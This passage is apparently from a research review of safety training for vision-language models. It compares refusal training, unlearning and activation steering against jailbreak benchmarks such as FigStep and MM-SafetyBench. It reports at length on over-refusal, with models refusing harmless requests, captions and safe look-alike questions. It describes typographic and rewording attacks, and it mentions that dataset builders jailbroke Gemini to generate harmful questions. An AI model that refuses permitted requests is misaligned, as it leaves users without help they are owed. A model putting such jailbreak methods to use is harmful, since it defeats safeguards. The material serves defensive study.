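The medically trained model also refused more harmless requests of certain types. On 1,000 questions from MMInstruct, an ordinary instruction data set, LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance fell from 100% to 88.4% after the medical training, but only to 99% after training on VLGuard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to refuse requests to describe an image, which are common in LLaVA-Med. Refusing about one harmless question in nine would be a serious fault in a product. The difference between the two results suggests that carefully chosen examples help a model learn which requests to refuse.

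Some apparently successful refusals were also mistakes. The tuned models declined to discuss the causes of a persistent headache and fever, or to list signs of arthritis. Both requests came from the attack benchmarks, so refusing them lowered ASR. The refusal examples used in training were all medical, so they may have directly improved the score on such items.

#### Scoring by refusal phrases

The very high starting figures depend partly on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate ASR, because MM-SafetyBench includes requests for financial and health advice that a model can answer harmlessly. ASR was lower for several topics when they scored responses with a guard model instead.

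Other researchers' figures vary widely. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on MM-SafetyBench at 21% to 66%, depending on the type of image (*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory*). On FigStep, Zong and colleagues measured almost the same ASR for untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B whether they judged responses by refusal phrases (90.4%) or with a guard model (88.8%). Under its own test conditions, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) reports an ASR of 15.47% for untuned LLaVA-1.5 and zero after training on VLGuard.

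The scoring problem weakens the 28.57% argument but doesn't overturn it. The untuned model's ASR, as judged by GPT-5 mini, was 58% on MM-SafetyBench images that combine a generated picture with typed words. Blind refusal would reduce that to about 41%, still far above 5.60%. A phrase match could mistake an answer that apologises and then helps for a refusal, but the answers in the published examples go on to give reasons for refusing.

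#### Safe versions of the same requests

A better test of judgement is to make a harmful request harmless while keeping its format. Zhang and colleagues rewrote unsafe questions this way and generated matching images. For example, they changed a request for tips on evading taxes to one for legal ways to reduce them. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard refused all the unsafe versions but answered at most 4.6% of the safe ones in any category. It had learned to refuse this format almost regardless of the request, although Zong and colleagues had found it as helpful on ordinary images as before the training.

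The experiment did not include a model trained on medical refusals, but it does show that a near-zero attack success rate on FigStep or MM-SafetyBench is weak support for the claim that LLaVA could already tell safe from unsafe.

#### Smaller shares of refusals

Wang and colleagues also added medical refusals to the full visual instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B. With about 13,000 refusals, equal to 2% of the original data, ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell to 58.93%, while ASR on FigStep barely changed, at 99.4%. With refusals at 5%, the figures were 60.12% and 99.8%. The researchers infer that refusals must make up a large enough share of the data to overcome the compliance bias.

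The share of refusals in the training data cannot explain the result by itself. VLGuard's unsafe pairs made up only about 0.3% of the data when Zong and colleagues mixed them into the same stage of training, yet FigStep ASR fell to zero. Wang and colleagues used more than six times as many refusals and had almost no effect on that test. Most likely, their model learned over a long training run to refuse only medical questions. VLGuard paired refusals with harmful requests, so even a narrow rule learned from it helped against attacks. These runs came from separate groups, but they are the best evidence here that unsafe content contributes something plain refusals do not.

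### Harm that the model can read

FigStep and many MM-SafetyBench images spell out the harmful request in words. A VLM that can read the words can apply what its language model learned from text. Success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise danger from a scene, such as a cliff edge or a railway track. VLSBench documents visual leakage, which causes a similar problem.

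In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models for detailed steps to perform a harmful activity shown in an image, either as a picture or as written words. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of requests with pictures and 89.2% of those with written words. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10.4% with pictures and 61.7% with written words.

They then looked for individual neurons that cause refusal. Each model had 48 to 130 such neurons for harmful text. Setting their activity to its average level on safe inputs lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used to find them. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. Refusal of visual harm may depend on many weak signals that this method cannot isolate, but even when an image was present,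 refusal depended mainly on the text neurons.

These findings fit the idea that Wang and colleagues' models were already able to refuse when they could read the harm. They give much less reason to think that training on plain refusals would make models good at judging scenes. Other researchers also trace the weakness to the step from text to images. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that training a model to understand images does not extend its text safety mechanism to them. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) find that adding an image shifts the model's internal representations away from those of the text-only inputs its language model was optimised for.

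### Do newer models still have a compliance bias?

Experiments on newer models test parts of these explanations but do not repeat the medical-refusal experiment. In most of the models that Li and colleagues tested, adding an image to a harmful written request no longer reduced refusals by much. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of such requests without an image and 98.1% with a harmful image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the previous generation, refusals fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

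Some models now have the opposite of compliance bias. The blank picture that Zhang and colleagues used in *The Uncontrolled Variable* raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts by 28 to 32 percentage points, much as it had for three commercial models. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B themselves with no external filter, so the increase came from the model itself. Three other open models showed no such increase.

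Qwen3-VL-8B also starts from a much lower ASR on FigStep than LLaVA did. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) reports 2.8% to 3.8% with no extra safety training, counting only the most harmful answers. ASR was much higher, around 30%, on another image-based attack in the same study. Given the safe and unsafe versions of requests described above, the untuned model refused 38% to 80% of the unsafe ones, depending on the category, and answered at least 95.9% of the safe ones. It could therefore distinguish many unsafe requests from safe ones, unlike VLGuard-trained LLaVA.

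VLGuard still lowers ASR on newer models, but by different amounts across benchmarks. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, which used GPT-4o as the judge, reports that VLGuard reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR on FigStep from 32.4% to 3.8%. On SPA-VL, where the harm more often depends on how the image and question relate, ASR fell only from 45.3% to 28.5%.

*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) found that protection depends on which kinds of input the training examples cover. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 harmful requests, presented as FigStep images and paired with refusals, along with some harmless examples. FigStep ASR fell from 48% to 2%. ASR on JOCR, another attack that puts text in images, was still 26%, compared with 4% for a model trained on JOCR examples. Both models' ASR was still 30% to 32% on a family of attacks that did not rely on embedded text in the same way. If a general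 reluctance to refuse were the whole problem, practice with one format should have helped more with the others.

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* surprisingly reduced attack success rate (ASR) without training models on refusals. It used 700 generated images of menacing scenes, with 4,200 neutral questions and factual answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's average ASR across three safety tests fell from 38.8% to 14.2%, about the same as with VLGuard. The model refused 2.6% of harmless questions, compared with 9% with VLGuard. Adding text-only safety data to the images raised ASR by 4 to 7 percentage points across the four models tested.

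Neither diagnosis predicts this. The training data had no unsafe requests, so the model couldn't have relearned forgotten refusals from it, and more examples of answering every question should have strengthened a compliance bias. The researchers propose that threatening images make a model more vigilant, and they found an internal feature that lowered ASR when they added it to the original model. That supports the idea that the model's internal state changes, but doesn't explain why threatening images should change it.

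## How far does text-only safety training carry over to images?

Later tests of text-only safety training found that it works well for some unsafe image-text pairs and poorly for others, although experiments from 2024 had seemed to show that it worked. The approach strengthens the language model's refusals with text, which is plentiful, and relies on the model to apply them to images. Where this works, developers may not need unsafe images at all.

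### Why text might be enough

The projector maps images into the same space as words, so the representation of a bomb photograph might be close enough to that of the word "bomb" for the model's existing refusal training to apply. Chakraborty and colleagues describe language as the bottleneck that all information passes through, and propose doing the safety training in language.

Without further training, refusals carry over to images only partly. *MMAligner* (2026) tested four open VLMs on unsafe requests from MM-SafetyBench, once as text alone and once as an image with text. The average refusal rate fell from about 57.5% for text to 25.9% with images, and two LLaVA models refused less than 5% of the image versions. Two other models compared the versions and rated at least 97% of the unsafe requests as having the same intent in both, which makes it less likely that refusals fell because the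 image versions were vaguer.

The case for transfer is stronger on the output side, because a harmful answer is text whether the request came as text or as an image. If a model has learned not to write instructions for building a bomb, it may not matter much whether the user typed the word "bomb" or uploaded a picture of one.

### Textual unlearning

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B and its successor, LLaVA-1.6-7B. They trained only the language model and left the encoder and projector unchanged. The training data had no images. Harmful questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of conversations for safety training, and ordinary ones from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Training combined three loss terms:

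- L_harm is the loss on a harmful answer to a harmful question. Training raises it, which makes the answer less probable.
- L_refusal is the loss on a refusal, such as "I cannot assist with this", to the same question. Training lowers it, so the model has something sensible to say in place of the harmful answer.
- L_utility measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary questions have moved from those of the original model. Training lowers it to preserve the model's other abilities.

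With the weights the researchers chose, training minimises:

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refusal + L_utility

They argue that unlearning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning on refusals. A model that has only learned to open with a refusal may keep complying if an attack gets it past the first few words, because each harmful word makes the next more likely. Unlearning also penalises later harmful words, so the model can still refuse partway through a response. In one example, the unlearned model starts a sentence as if to explain how to make the drug equipment in a picture, then finishes it by declining.

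They then measured attack success rate (ASR) on two kinds of image-text attack, using a guard model to judge whether each attack succeeded. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs optimised images with harmless-sounding prompts, and JailBreakV mixes attacks from eight sources.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak in Pieces ASR | JailBreakV ASR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 75.69% | 37.50% | – |
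| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text unlearning | 7.52% | 1.79% | 2.21 hours |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image-text unlearning | 28.47% | 21.03% | 14.71 hours |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | None | 54.86% | 40.72% | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Text unlearning | 2.08% | 1.57% | 2.26 hours |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Image-text unlearning | 26.84% | 19.97% | 14.77 hours |

Text unlearning defended better against both attacks than image-text unlearning and took less than a sixth of the time. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary visual questions went from 68.2% to 68.5% after text unlearning but fell to 66.4% after image-text unlearning. Three volunteers who judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them reached the same ranking.

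The comparison gave text an advantage, however, because the image-text version trained only on FigStep, a small set of typographic attacks, while the text version trained on a broad collection of harmful conversations. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker image-text result to poor coverage, and supervised fine-tuning on more varied image-text attacks lowered ASR to between 5% and 8%. The experiment therefore shows that broad text data beats narrow image-text data, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that image-text data offers no potential benefit.

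Text-only training saves only about 12 hours of compute on a single modest GPU. Not having to collect unsafe image-text pairs would be a much larger saving. The researchers did not measure how often the models refused safe requests that resemble attacks, so indiscriminate refusal could account for some of the fall in attack success rate.

### When the question gives away the harm

*VLSBench* proposes that text training also did so well because the tests had visual leakage, which let a model trained only on text pass them without using the pictures. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, the user asks how to get the objects in a picture onto a plane without being detected. The objects are drug pipes, but the question would be suspicious whatever they were.

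The researchers behind *VLSBench* define leakage with a guard model, J, that judges a question, T, with or without its image, I. An unsafe pair leaks if:

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

They applied this test to four safety data sets, using Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge. It flagged 54.8% of the FigStep pairs when given the image, and it also flagged 54.4% from the text alone. The difference was below one percentage point in every set.

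That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a guard model that mostly ignores images would produce it too. The published examples are stronger evidence. One is a question about which of the firearms in a picture would be best for an undetected killing, which would be unsafe with any picture.

To see how much the leakage mattered, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on written refusals only and compared it with versions trained on image-text pairs. They then built a test set without leakage, in four steps:

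1. They collected harmful objects and situations from ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o write an image description and a harmful question about each. For existing images, another VLM wrote the harmful question.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each question to remove the harmful content while keeping its purpose. It then discarded questions that still gave away the harm or had lost their original meaning.
3. An image generator produced pictures from the descriptions, over several rounds.
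4. A VLM removed pairs that were safe or whose picture and question did not match.

The finished set covers six categories of harm. Its pictures include drugs and syringes, and its questions include bland ones, such as one about getting fast results with "this equipment". The table gives the share of safe responses on three older tests and on the new set, so higher is better.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on | JailBreakV, jailbreak prompts | FigStep | VLSafe | VLSBench |
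|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 42.9% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Text only (SFT) | 93.2% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| VLGuard image-text pairs (SFT) | 66.1% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| SPA-VL image-text pairs (DPO) | 96.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% |

On the older tests, text-only training matched image-text training or came close, and on JailBreakV it beat VLGuard by 27 points. On *VLSBench*, image-text training did better. The fairest comparison is with VLGuard, which used the same number of examples and the same training method as the text-only version, and led by 7.3 points. SPA-VL did better still, but it used about 30,000 examples and preference optimisation, so the images may not explain all of its advantage.

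Leakage therefore explains much of why text training had seemed sufficient. But the best image-text training still left the model responding unsafely to nearly three-quarters of the pairs. Text training also more than doubled the untuned model's score. Among other models of the time, GPT-4o responded safely to 21.4% of the pairs and Gemini Pro to 49.8%.

Text training also had mixed effects on general performance. Qwen2-VL's score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.1% to 43.8%, about twice the drop from training on VLGuard. Its score on MM-Vet, another general test, rose substantially.

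### Ten models under eight image conditions

The models in *VLSBench* are now old, but in August 2026 Li and colleagues tested ten recent models and separated the effect of the picture from that of the question. They tested each of 472 harmful requests with three questions: the request itself, an unrelated safe question, and a neutral one that asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed. Each question appeared under eight image conditions, for about 11,300 inputs per model: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written out in three styles.

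The table shows how often seven of the models refused.

| Model | Harmful question, harmful picture | Safe question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harm written in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 95.6% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.1% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 97.5% | 17.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
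| InternVL3.5-14B | 87.4% | 8.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Refusal depended mainly on the question. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of harmful questions under every image condition. Nine refused safe questions less than 26% of the time even when the image was harmful, while the tenth, Qwen3-VL-2B, refused 41.6% of the time.

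Those low figures are mostly good news. The safe questions came from a general collection and were unrelated to the pictures. If someone asks about the history of jazz alongside a photograph of a weapon, the model should answer, and Li and colleagues count a refusal as over-refusal. By that standard, Gemma-4-31B wrongly refused about one question in six. Answering would be a mistake only if the picture changed the likely use of the answer, as when a photographer standing on a railway track asks for camera settings.

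The neutral question is a better test of whether a model uses the image, since only the image contains the harm. All ten models refused written harm more often than pictured harm. The gap was 6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 43 for the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B, which refused harmful pictures far less often than the ordinary version. Still, four models refused about 90% of harmful pictures, so recent training has taught some VLMs to refuse when the harm is in an image. The experiment doesn't show whether they learned this from text or from images.

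Some evidence from inside the models supports transfer. When Li and colleagues suppressed the text neurons, refusal of harmful pictures paired with the neutral question also fell in nine of the ten models, by about 20 points on average across all ten. The models evidently use some of the same neurons to refuse harmful text and harmful pictures.

The rest of the visual signal was harder to locate. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers removed directions from the model's internal representations, starting with those that best separated harmful inputs from safe ones. Removing five directions had nearly the full effect for text, but for images the effect kept growing up to 50. The text effect was only a few points larger than the effect of removing random directions, so this is weaker evidence than the neuron experiment.

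The harmful requests were also ones that models tend to refuse in text. The results could differ for subtler dangers, which models often miss even in text.

### Steering with a refusal direction

If unsafe images already partly activate the refusal mechanism a model learned from text, amplifying that signal might be enough to make it refuse. In June 2026, D'Incà and colleagues introduced Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), which adjusts a VLM's internal activations while the model runs. It needs no retraining and no unsafe images.

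The method starts with 100 harmful and 100 harmless written prompts. The researchers keep the harmful prompts that the model refuses and the harmless ones that it answers, record the activation at the end of each prompt, and average the two groups. The refusal direction at a given layer is the difference between the averages:

d = μ_refused − μ_answered

After scaling d to length 1, they can measure how far any new input points towards refusal by projecting its activation, h, onto d. Their first attempt simply amplified this projection, with α setting the strength:

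h′ = h + α(h · d)d

A direction found with text was tested on three models by asking them to caption safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the models refused more of the unsafe images than the safe ones, so the direction did carry over to images. But they also refused many safe images, including 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3.

#### Why safe images drift towards refusal

Any picture, safe or not, adds a large common component to the activation, and this component points towards refusal. Amplifying the projection therefore pushes the activations for almost every image towards refusal. This might also help explain why attaching a blank picture made some models refuse more harmless prompts in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

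*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) likewise reports that the shift caused by images makes a refusal direction less reliable at separating safe inputs from unsafe ones. It estimates the shift from matched text and image-text inputs. D'Incà and colleagues found that they could estimate it from randomly coloured images, which contain no objects or scenes. They average the activations for 128 of these and subtract the result from each new activation:

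h_c = h − μ_colour

Suppose a safe photograph has a projection of 6 and an unsafe one has 8. Both are positive, so the first method would push both towards refusal. If the coloured images average 7, subtracting that average gives −1 and +1, and only the unsafe photograph still points towards refusal.

MARS leaves the model alone if the new projection is zero or negative. If it is positive, MARS moves the activation along d by a distance r:

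h′ = h + r d

Here r is the distance from h_c to the nearer of the two text averages, re-centred in the same way. This makes the push large enough to matter but keeps it within the range of activations seen with the text prompts. The researchers also use no unsafe images to choose the layer, mainly checking how well each layer separates a second set of harmful and harmless prompts.

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images, compared with 7.3% with the full method. Using eight coloured images gave almost the same results as using 128.

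#### Results on images, ability and video

The table compares each model before and after steering. The first two result columns cover caption requests, MMMU-Pro tests general ability, and the videos are unsafe clips paired with harmless-sounding questions.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy | Unsafe videos refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 26.5% → 26.6% | Not tested |
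| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 34.8% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 36.5% → 36.5% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 35.6% → 24.5% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

A caption request contains no information about the picture, so the extra refusals of unsafe images must depend on what the images contain, not on visual leakage. These refusals are better evidence for transfer from text than the attack success rates for textual unlearning.

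Refusing to caption an unsafe image is not always right, however. A content moderator or a blind person may have good reason to ask what a violent photograph shows. The test measures whether steering makes a model react to unsafe images, which is only part of deciding whether to help.

The side effects also varied by model. InternVL3.5 went from refusing one safe image in 200 to refusing one in ten. Qwen3.5 lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro, nearly a third of its score, while the other four models lost nothing. The researchers report no refusal rates for harmless videos, so some of the video gains could come from over-refusal.

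Training on unsafe images still had advantages. SASA, which trains a safety classifier on the model's activations using image-text data, beat MARS on video for three of the four models. InternVL3.5, for example, refused 76.9% of unsafe videos with SASA and 11.9% with MARS. But SASA also made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of safe images.

MARS can amplify only what the language model has learned. D'Incà and colleagues tested this limit with LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused 33 of the 100 harmful prompts used to find the steering direction. Steering still raised its refusal rate on unsafe images by 28.1 points.

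### The unsafe pairs that text misses

Text-derived methods are most reliable when the question states the harm or the image contains it in writing. With re-centring, they also work on many images of plainly harmful things, even when the question is neutral. They are much less reliable when the harm is in a small visual detail or comes only from the combination of image and question.

Small details are a problem even when another model first captions the image. *VLSBench* found that models responded more safely when they received a caption in place of the image. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dangers that the questions do not reveal, repeated the test on 400 examples. Two models did not improve and the third gained only about 4.75%, because captions often left out the detail that made the situation dangerous. For example, a caption might mention someone cleaning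 a sink but not the labels on the two bottles beside it.

Requests that are harmful only in combination with an image are difficult for a different reason. Written safety data mostly teaches a model to recognise requests that are harmful on their own, and a question about where to practise running doesn't resemble those. Xiao and colleagues argue that existing safety methods often fail to make a model detect the danger in such cases, and are trying to transfer the signal that harmful text produces.

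MARS might catch some combinations, since it uses the activation after the model has processed both the image and the question. In one published example, a user asks how to hide the marks on a child's arm in a video. The user could be asking about a birthmark or trying to conceal abuse. Molmo2 originally suggested long sleeves and make-up, but it refused when steered. D'Incà and colleagues did not systematically test MARS on pairs whose image and question are each harmless, such as the runner on the ledge. Steering towards refusal may also produce the wrong response to such pairs. Molmo2's refusal in the child example was a one-line apology that did not mention possible abuse or suggest getting help.

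## What goes wrong when training examples are few and alike?

A model must be trained on at least some unsafe image-question pairs to catch the cases that text training misses. If the set is small, many kinds of unsafe request will have hardly any examples, and the examples tend to share accidental features, such as a turn of phrase, that the model can learn to recognise instead of the harm.

### How thinly 2,000 examples spread

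If VLGuard's roughly 2,000 unsafe pairs were spread evenly over 55 subcategories of harm and four placements, there would be about nine of each kind. Suppose, for illustration, that users can also present a request in five forms: a photograph, a drawing, a screenshot, typed text inside an image, or a series of images.

55 × 4 × 5 = 1,100 cells

2,000 / 1,100 ≈ 1.8 examples per cell

If the examples fell into these cells at random, about 180 cells would have none at all.

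The same 2,000 pairs would still provide about 36 examples of each subcategory, 500 of each placement and 400 of each form. A model that has learned about forged documents from photographs, and about typed requests from other topics, might refuse a typed request for a forged document even if its training data included no such request.

Shayegani and colleagues found some transfer of this kind when they trained VLMs to refuse harmful requests to mark a point or draw a box on an image. Only one in six refusals in their training data responded to a request for a written answer, yet every model they trained became more likely to refuse such requests. On a benchmark not included in the training data, the refusal rate for written answers rose from 45.7% to 79.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B improved even when its training mixture had no written-answer examples. But the models already refused many requests for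 written answers before this training, so the result shows that training on one form of request can strengthen existing refusals in another, but does not show that it can create them.

### Training on one type of attack or on eight

Chakraborty and colleagues compared narrow and varied training data. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse either FigStep's typographic attacks or a selection from JailBreakV's eight sources. They also trained both versions on ordinary visual questions. The table shows attack success rate (ASR) as judged by a guard model and by three volunteers.

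| Refusal training | Jailbreak in Pieces (guard model) | Jailbreak in Pieces (volunteers) | FigStep (volunteers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69% | 92.00% | 53.84% |
| FigStep only | 61.11% | 32.69% | 30.76% |
| JailBreakV | 7.86% | 19.2% | 16.53% |

Jailbreak in Pieces is the fairest test because neither version was trained on it. By the guard model's scores, training on the narrow data barely helped, while training on the varied data stopped most attacks. LLaVA-1.6-7B showed the same pattern, with its attack success rate (ASR) falling from 54.86% to 53.31% after narrow training and to 4.85% after varied training.

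Variety may not fully explain the better results from training on JailBreakV. FigStep is a small data set and JailBreakV has about 28,000 samples, though Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how many they used for training. The two training runs took about the same time, 13.7 and 14.3 hours, so the models probably received similar amounts of training, but the FigStep run must have repeated the same few examples more often. JailBreakV also includes some attacks that resemble FigStep's, which gives the model trained on it an advantage on FigStep. The two sets also cover different harmful topics as well as different types of attack.

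The difference is also much smaller in the volunteers' ratings. Each volunteer rated only 252 outputs, but they could correct some of the guard model's mistakes. For example, a tuned model sometimes read out the harmful text in a picture and then stopped, which the guard model counted as a harmful answer.

Chakraborty and colleagues did not set aside any FigStep examples for testing, so the narrow version was tested on the same attacks it had trained on. It still gave harmful answers to 30.76% of them, which suggests that it had not learned its own examples well. When the researchers used unlearning on the same narrow data, the volunteers judged 4.61% of the answers to FigStep and 16.15% of the answers to Jailbreak in Pieces harmful, slightly lower rates than with SFT on the varied data. In the volunteers' ratings, the training method therefore mattered at least as much as the data.

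Varied training also made LLaVA-1.5's answers to factual questions less appealing, as measured by a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The average score was 0.49 before training, 0.27 after training on JailBreakV, and 0.55 after training on FigStep. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions barely changed in either case.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested whether training a text-only guard model on more kinds of failure helps it detect a kind absent from its training data. More variety reliably improved detection of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but for some other failures it made little difference or made detection worse.

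### Learning the wording instead of the harm

Even a large set of examples can teach a model the wrong lesson if the safe and unsafe questions are written in different styles. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of the questions in VLGuard. More than 80% of the safe questions began with the same common word, while another opening word appeared only in unsafe questions, though neither word has anything to do with harm.

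Training rewards a model for picking up such patterns. VLGuard has about 1,000 safe questions, so at least 800 start with the common word. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 2,000 unsafe questions, or another 100, also start with it. A model that answered every question that starts with this word, without considering anything else, would be right on 800 of 900 questions, or 89%. The opening word is also much easier to detect than harmful content in a picture.

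Chen and colleagues reworded questions from VLGuard's test set to find out whether LLaVA-1.5-7B had learned this shortcut. Small changes in wording made the tuned models answer unsafe questions they had refused, and refuse safe questions they had answered.

| Safety training | ASR, original wording | ASR, changed wording | Over-refusal, original wording | Over-refusal, changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
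| None | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| SFT, VLGuard mixed into instruction tuning | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| SFT, VLGuard afterwards | 0.23% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% |

The near-zero ASR that made VLGuard look effective therefore depended partly on test questions being worded like the training questions. Changing the wording also raised ASR on other benchmarks. For the model trained with VLGuard mixed in, it rose from 0.6% to 48.81% on MM-SafetyBench and from zero to 20% on FigStep.

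The increases in ASR are probably somewhat exaggerated. An attack counted as successful if any of three rewordings worked, which raises ASR even for the untuned model. With a single rewording, ASR on VLGuard for the mixed-in model was 24.66%. The judge model also checked only whether answers were detailed and relevant, so it could have counted a useful warning as unsafe. The over-refusal figures show a larger effect and have neither problem, since they count refusals after a single rewording.

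Several checks support the explanation that the model relied on particular words. Rewordings that left out the word associated with safe questions had little effect on ASR. Chen and colleagues found that hiding this word from the model made refusal much more likely, while hiding the word associated with unsafe questions made refusal less likely. Adding noise or blur to the images, or changing their colours, changed ASR and over-refusal by only about a percentage point. A jailbreak that adds an optimised string of characters raised ASR to only 5.54%, so the tuned model resisted this elaborate attack much better than it resisted ordinary rewording.

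This may help explain why LLaVA trained on VLGuard refused nearly all the harmless versions of unsafe requests described earlier. Shayegani and colleagues cite a 2026 result from Rong and colleagues in which fine-tuning a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on VLGuard raised its refusal rate on MOSSBench from 21% to 95%. MOSSBench is a set of harmless requests that look risky. The result does not show whether opening words caused the increase. The answers in the training data may matter too, since *SafeCoT* (2025) found that training on direct refusals tends to cause over-refusal, while adding short reasoning to the answers gives a better balance.

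### Unlearning as a remedy

SFT teaches a model which questions to refuse, so it can also teach accidental links between questions and refusals. Chen and colleagues tried two forms of unlearning that do not use refusals as targets. One of them, negative preference optimisation (NPO), resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO) without a preferred answer. It treats the unsafe material as the rejected answer and trains the model to give it a lower probability than a frozen copy of the starting model does.

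Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes unsafe material. For each unsafe question and harmful answer, x, training minimises:

L_unsafe = ‖M(x) − c v‖²

M(x) is the model's activations at chosen middle layers, v is a random vector and c sets its size. As the loss falls, the activations come to resemble noise, and the model can no longer use them to write a relevant answer. A second loss keeps the activations for safe examples close to those of the original model, and ordinary fine-tuning on safe examples helps keep training stable.

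Both methods were much less sensitive to wording than supervised fine-tuning, although the attack success rate with RMU still rose from about 1% to 10%. General ability fell slightly. With RMU, accuracy on a standard visual question-answering test fell from 78.53% to 77.04%.

Unlearning also needed little data. With a tenth of the safety examples, RMU had an ASR of 22.12% when the wording changed, less than half that of SFT with the full set, and it refused fewer than 2% of the safe questions. To avoid this shortcut, changing the training method can help more than collecting ten times as many examples.

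But a low ASR here can come from irrelevant answers rather than refusals. On unsafe questions in their original wording, 93.96% of the RMU model's responses were irrelevant and only 4.75% were refusals. NPO produced irrelevant responses 46.42% of the time. An irrelevant answer may hinder someone who wants to build a weapon, but it won't warn a runner about a cliff edge. The over-refusal measure counts only refusals, so irrelevant answers to safe questions could also go uncounted. The small loss of accuracy on ordinary visual questions suggests that such answers were not widespread. Chen and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

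### How SPA-VL adds more examples and more variety

SPA-VL is a much larger and more varied data set, and its creators tested the effects of its size and variety. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, automated the whole process:

1. They defined 53 subcategories of harm and used six search terms for each to find pictures in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images with captions.
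2. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision described each picture and wrote an easy question about it. A second Gemini model turned this into a harder question and a harmful statement. It normally avoided harmful content, so the researchers used a jailbreak.
3. Twelve VLMs answered the questions. For each question, the researchers picked two answers from models with different safety ratings.
4. GPT-4V chose the better answer for harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, to reduce bias towards whichever answer came first.

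The SPA-VL training set has 93,258 questions about 31,894 pictures. A guard model rated only 49% of the questions unsafe, which would mean about 46,000 clearly unsafe pairs, though it may have missed some questions that are harmful only because of the picture. The guard model also rated 11.7% of the preferred answers unsafe, compared with 42.23% of the rejected ones, so a model trained on SPA-VL will sometimes learn to prefer a harmful answer.

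Developers can use the preferences to train a model with DPO or with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that relies on a reward model trained on the same preferences. The researchers applied both methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B.

#### Data scale

The table shows the results for DPO. AdvBench consists of harmful written requests, and its harder version adds an instruction to begin the reply by agreeing. HarmEval is SPA-VL's own test of 265 questions, and the helpfulness score comes from comparisons by GPT-4.

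| Training examples | MM-SafetyBench ASR | AdvBench ASR, harder version | HarmEval, unsafe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.94% | 99.62% | 43.40% | 51.0% |
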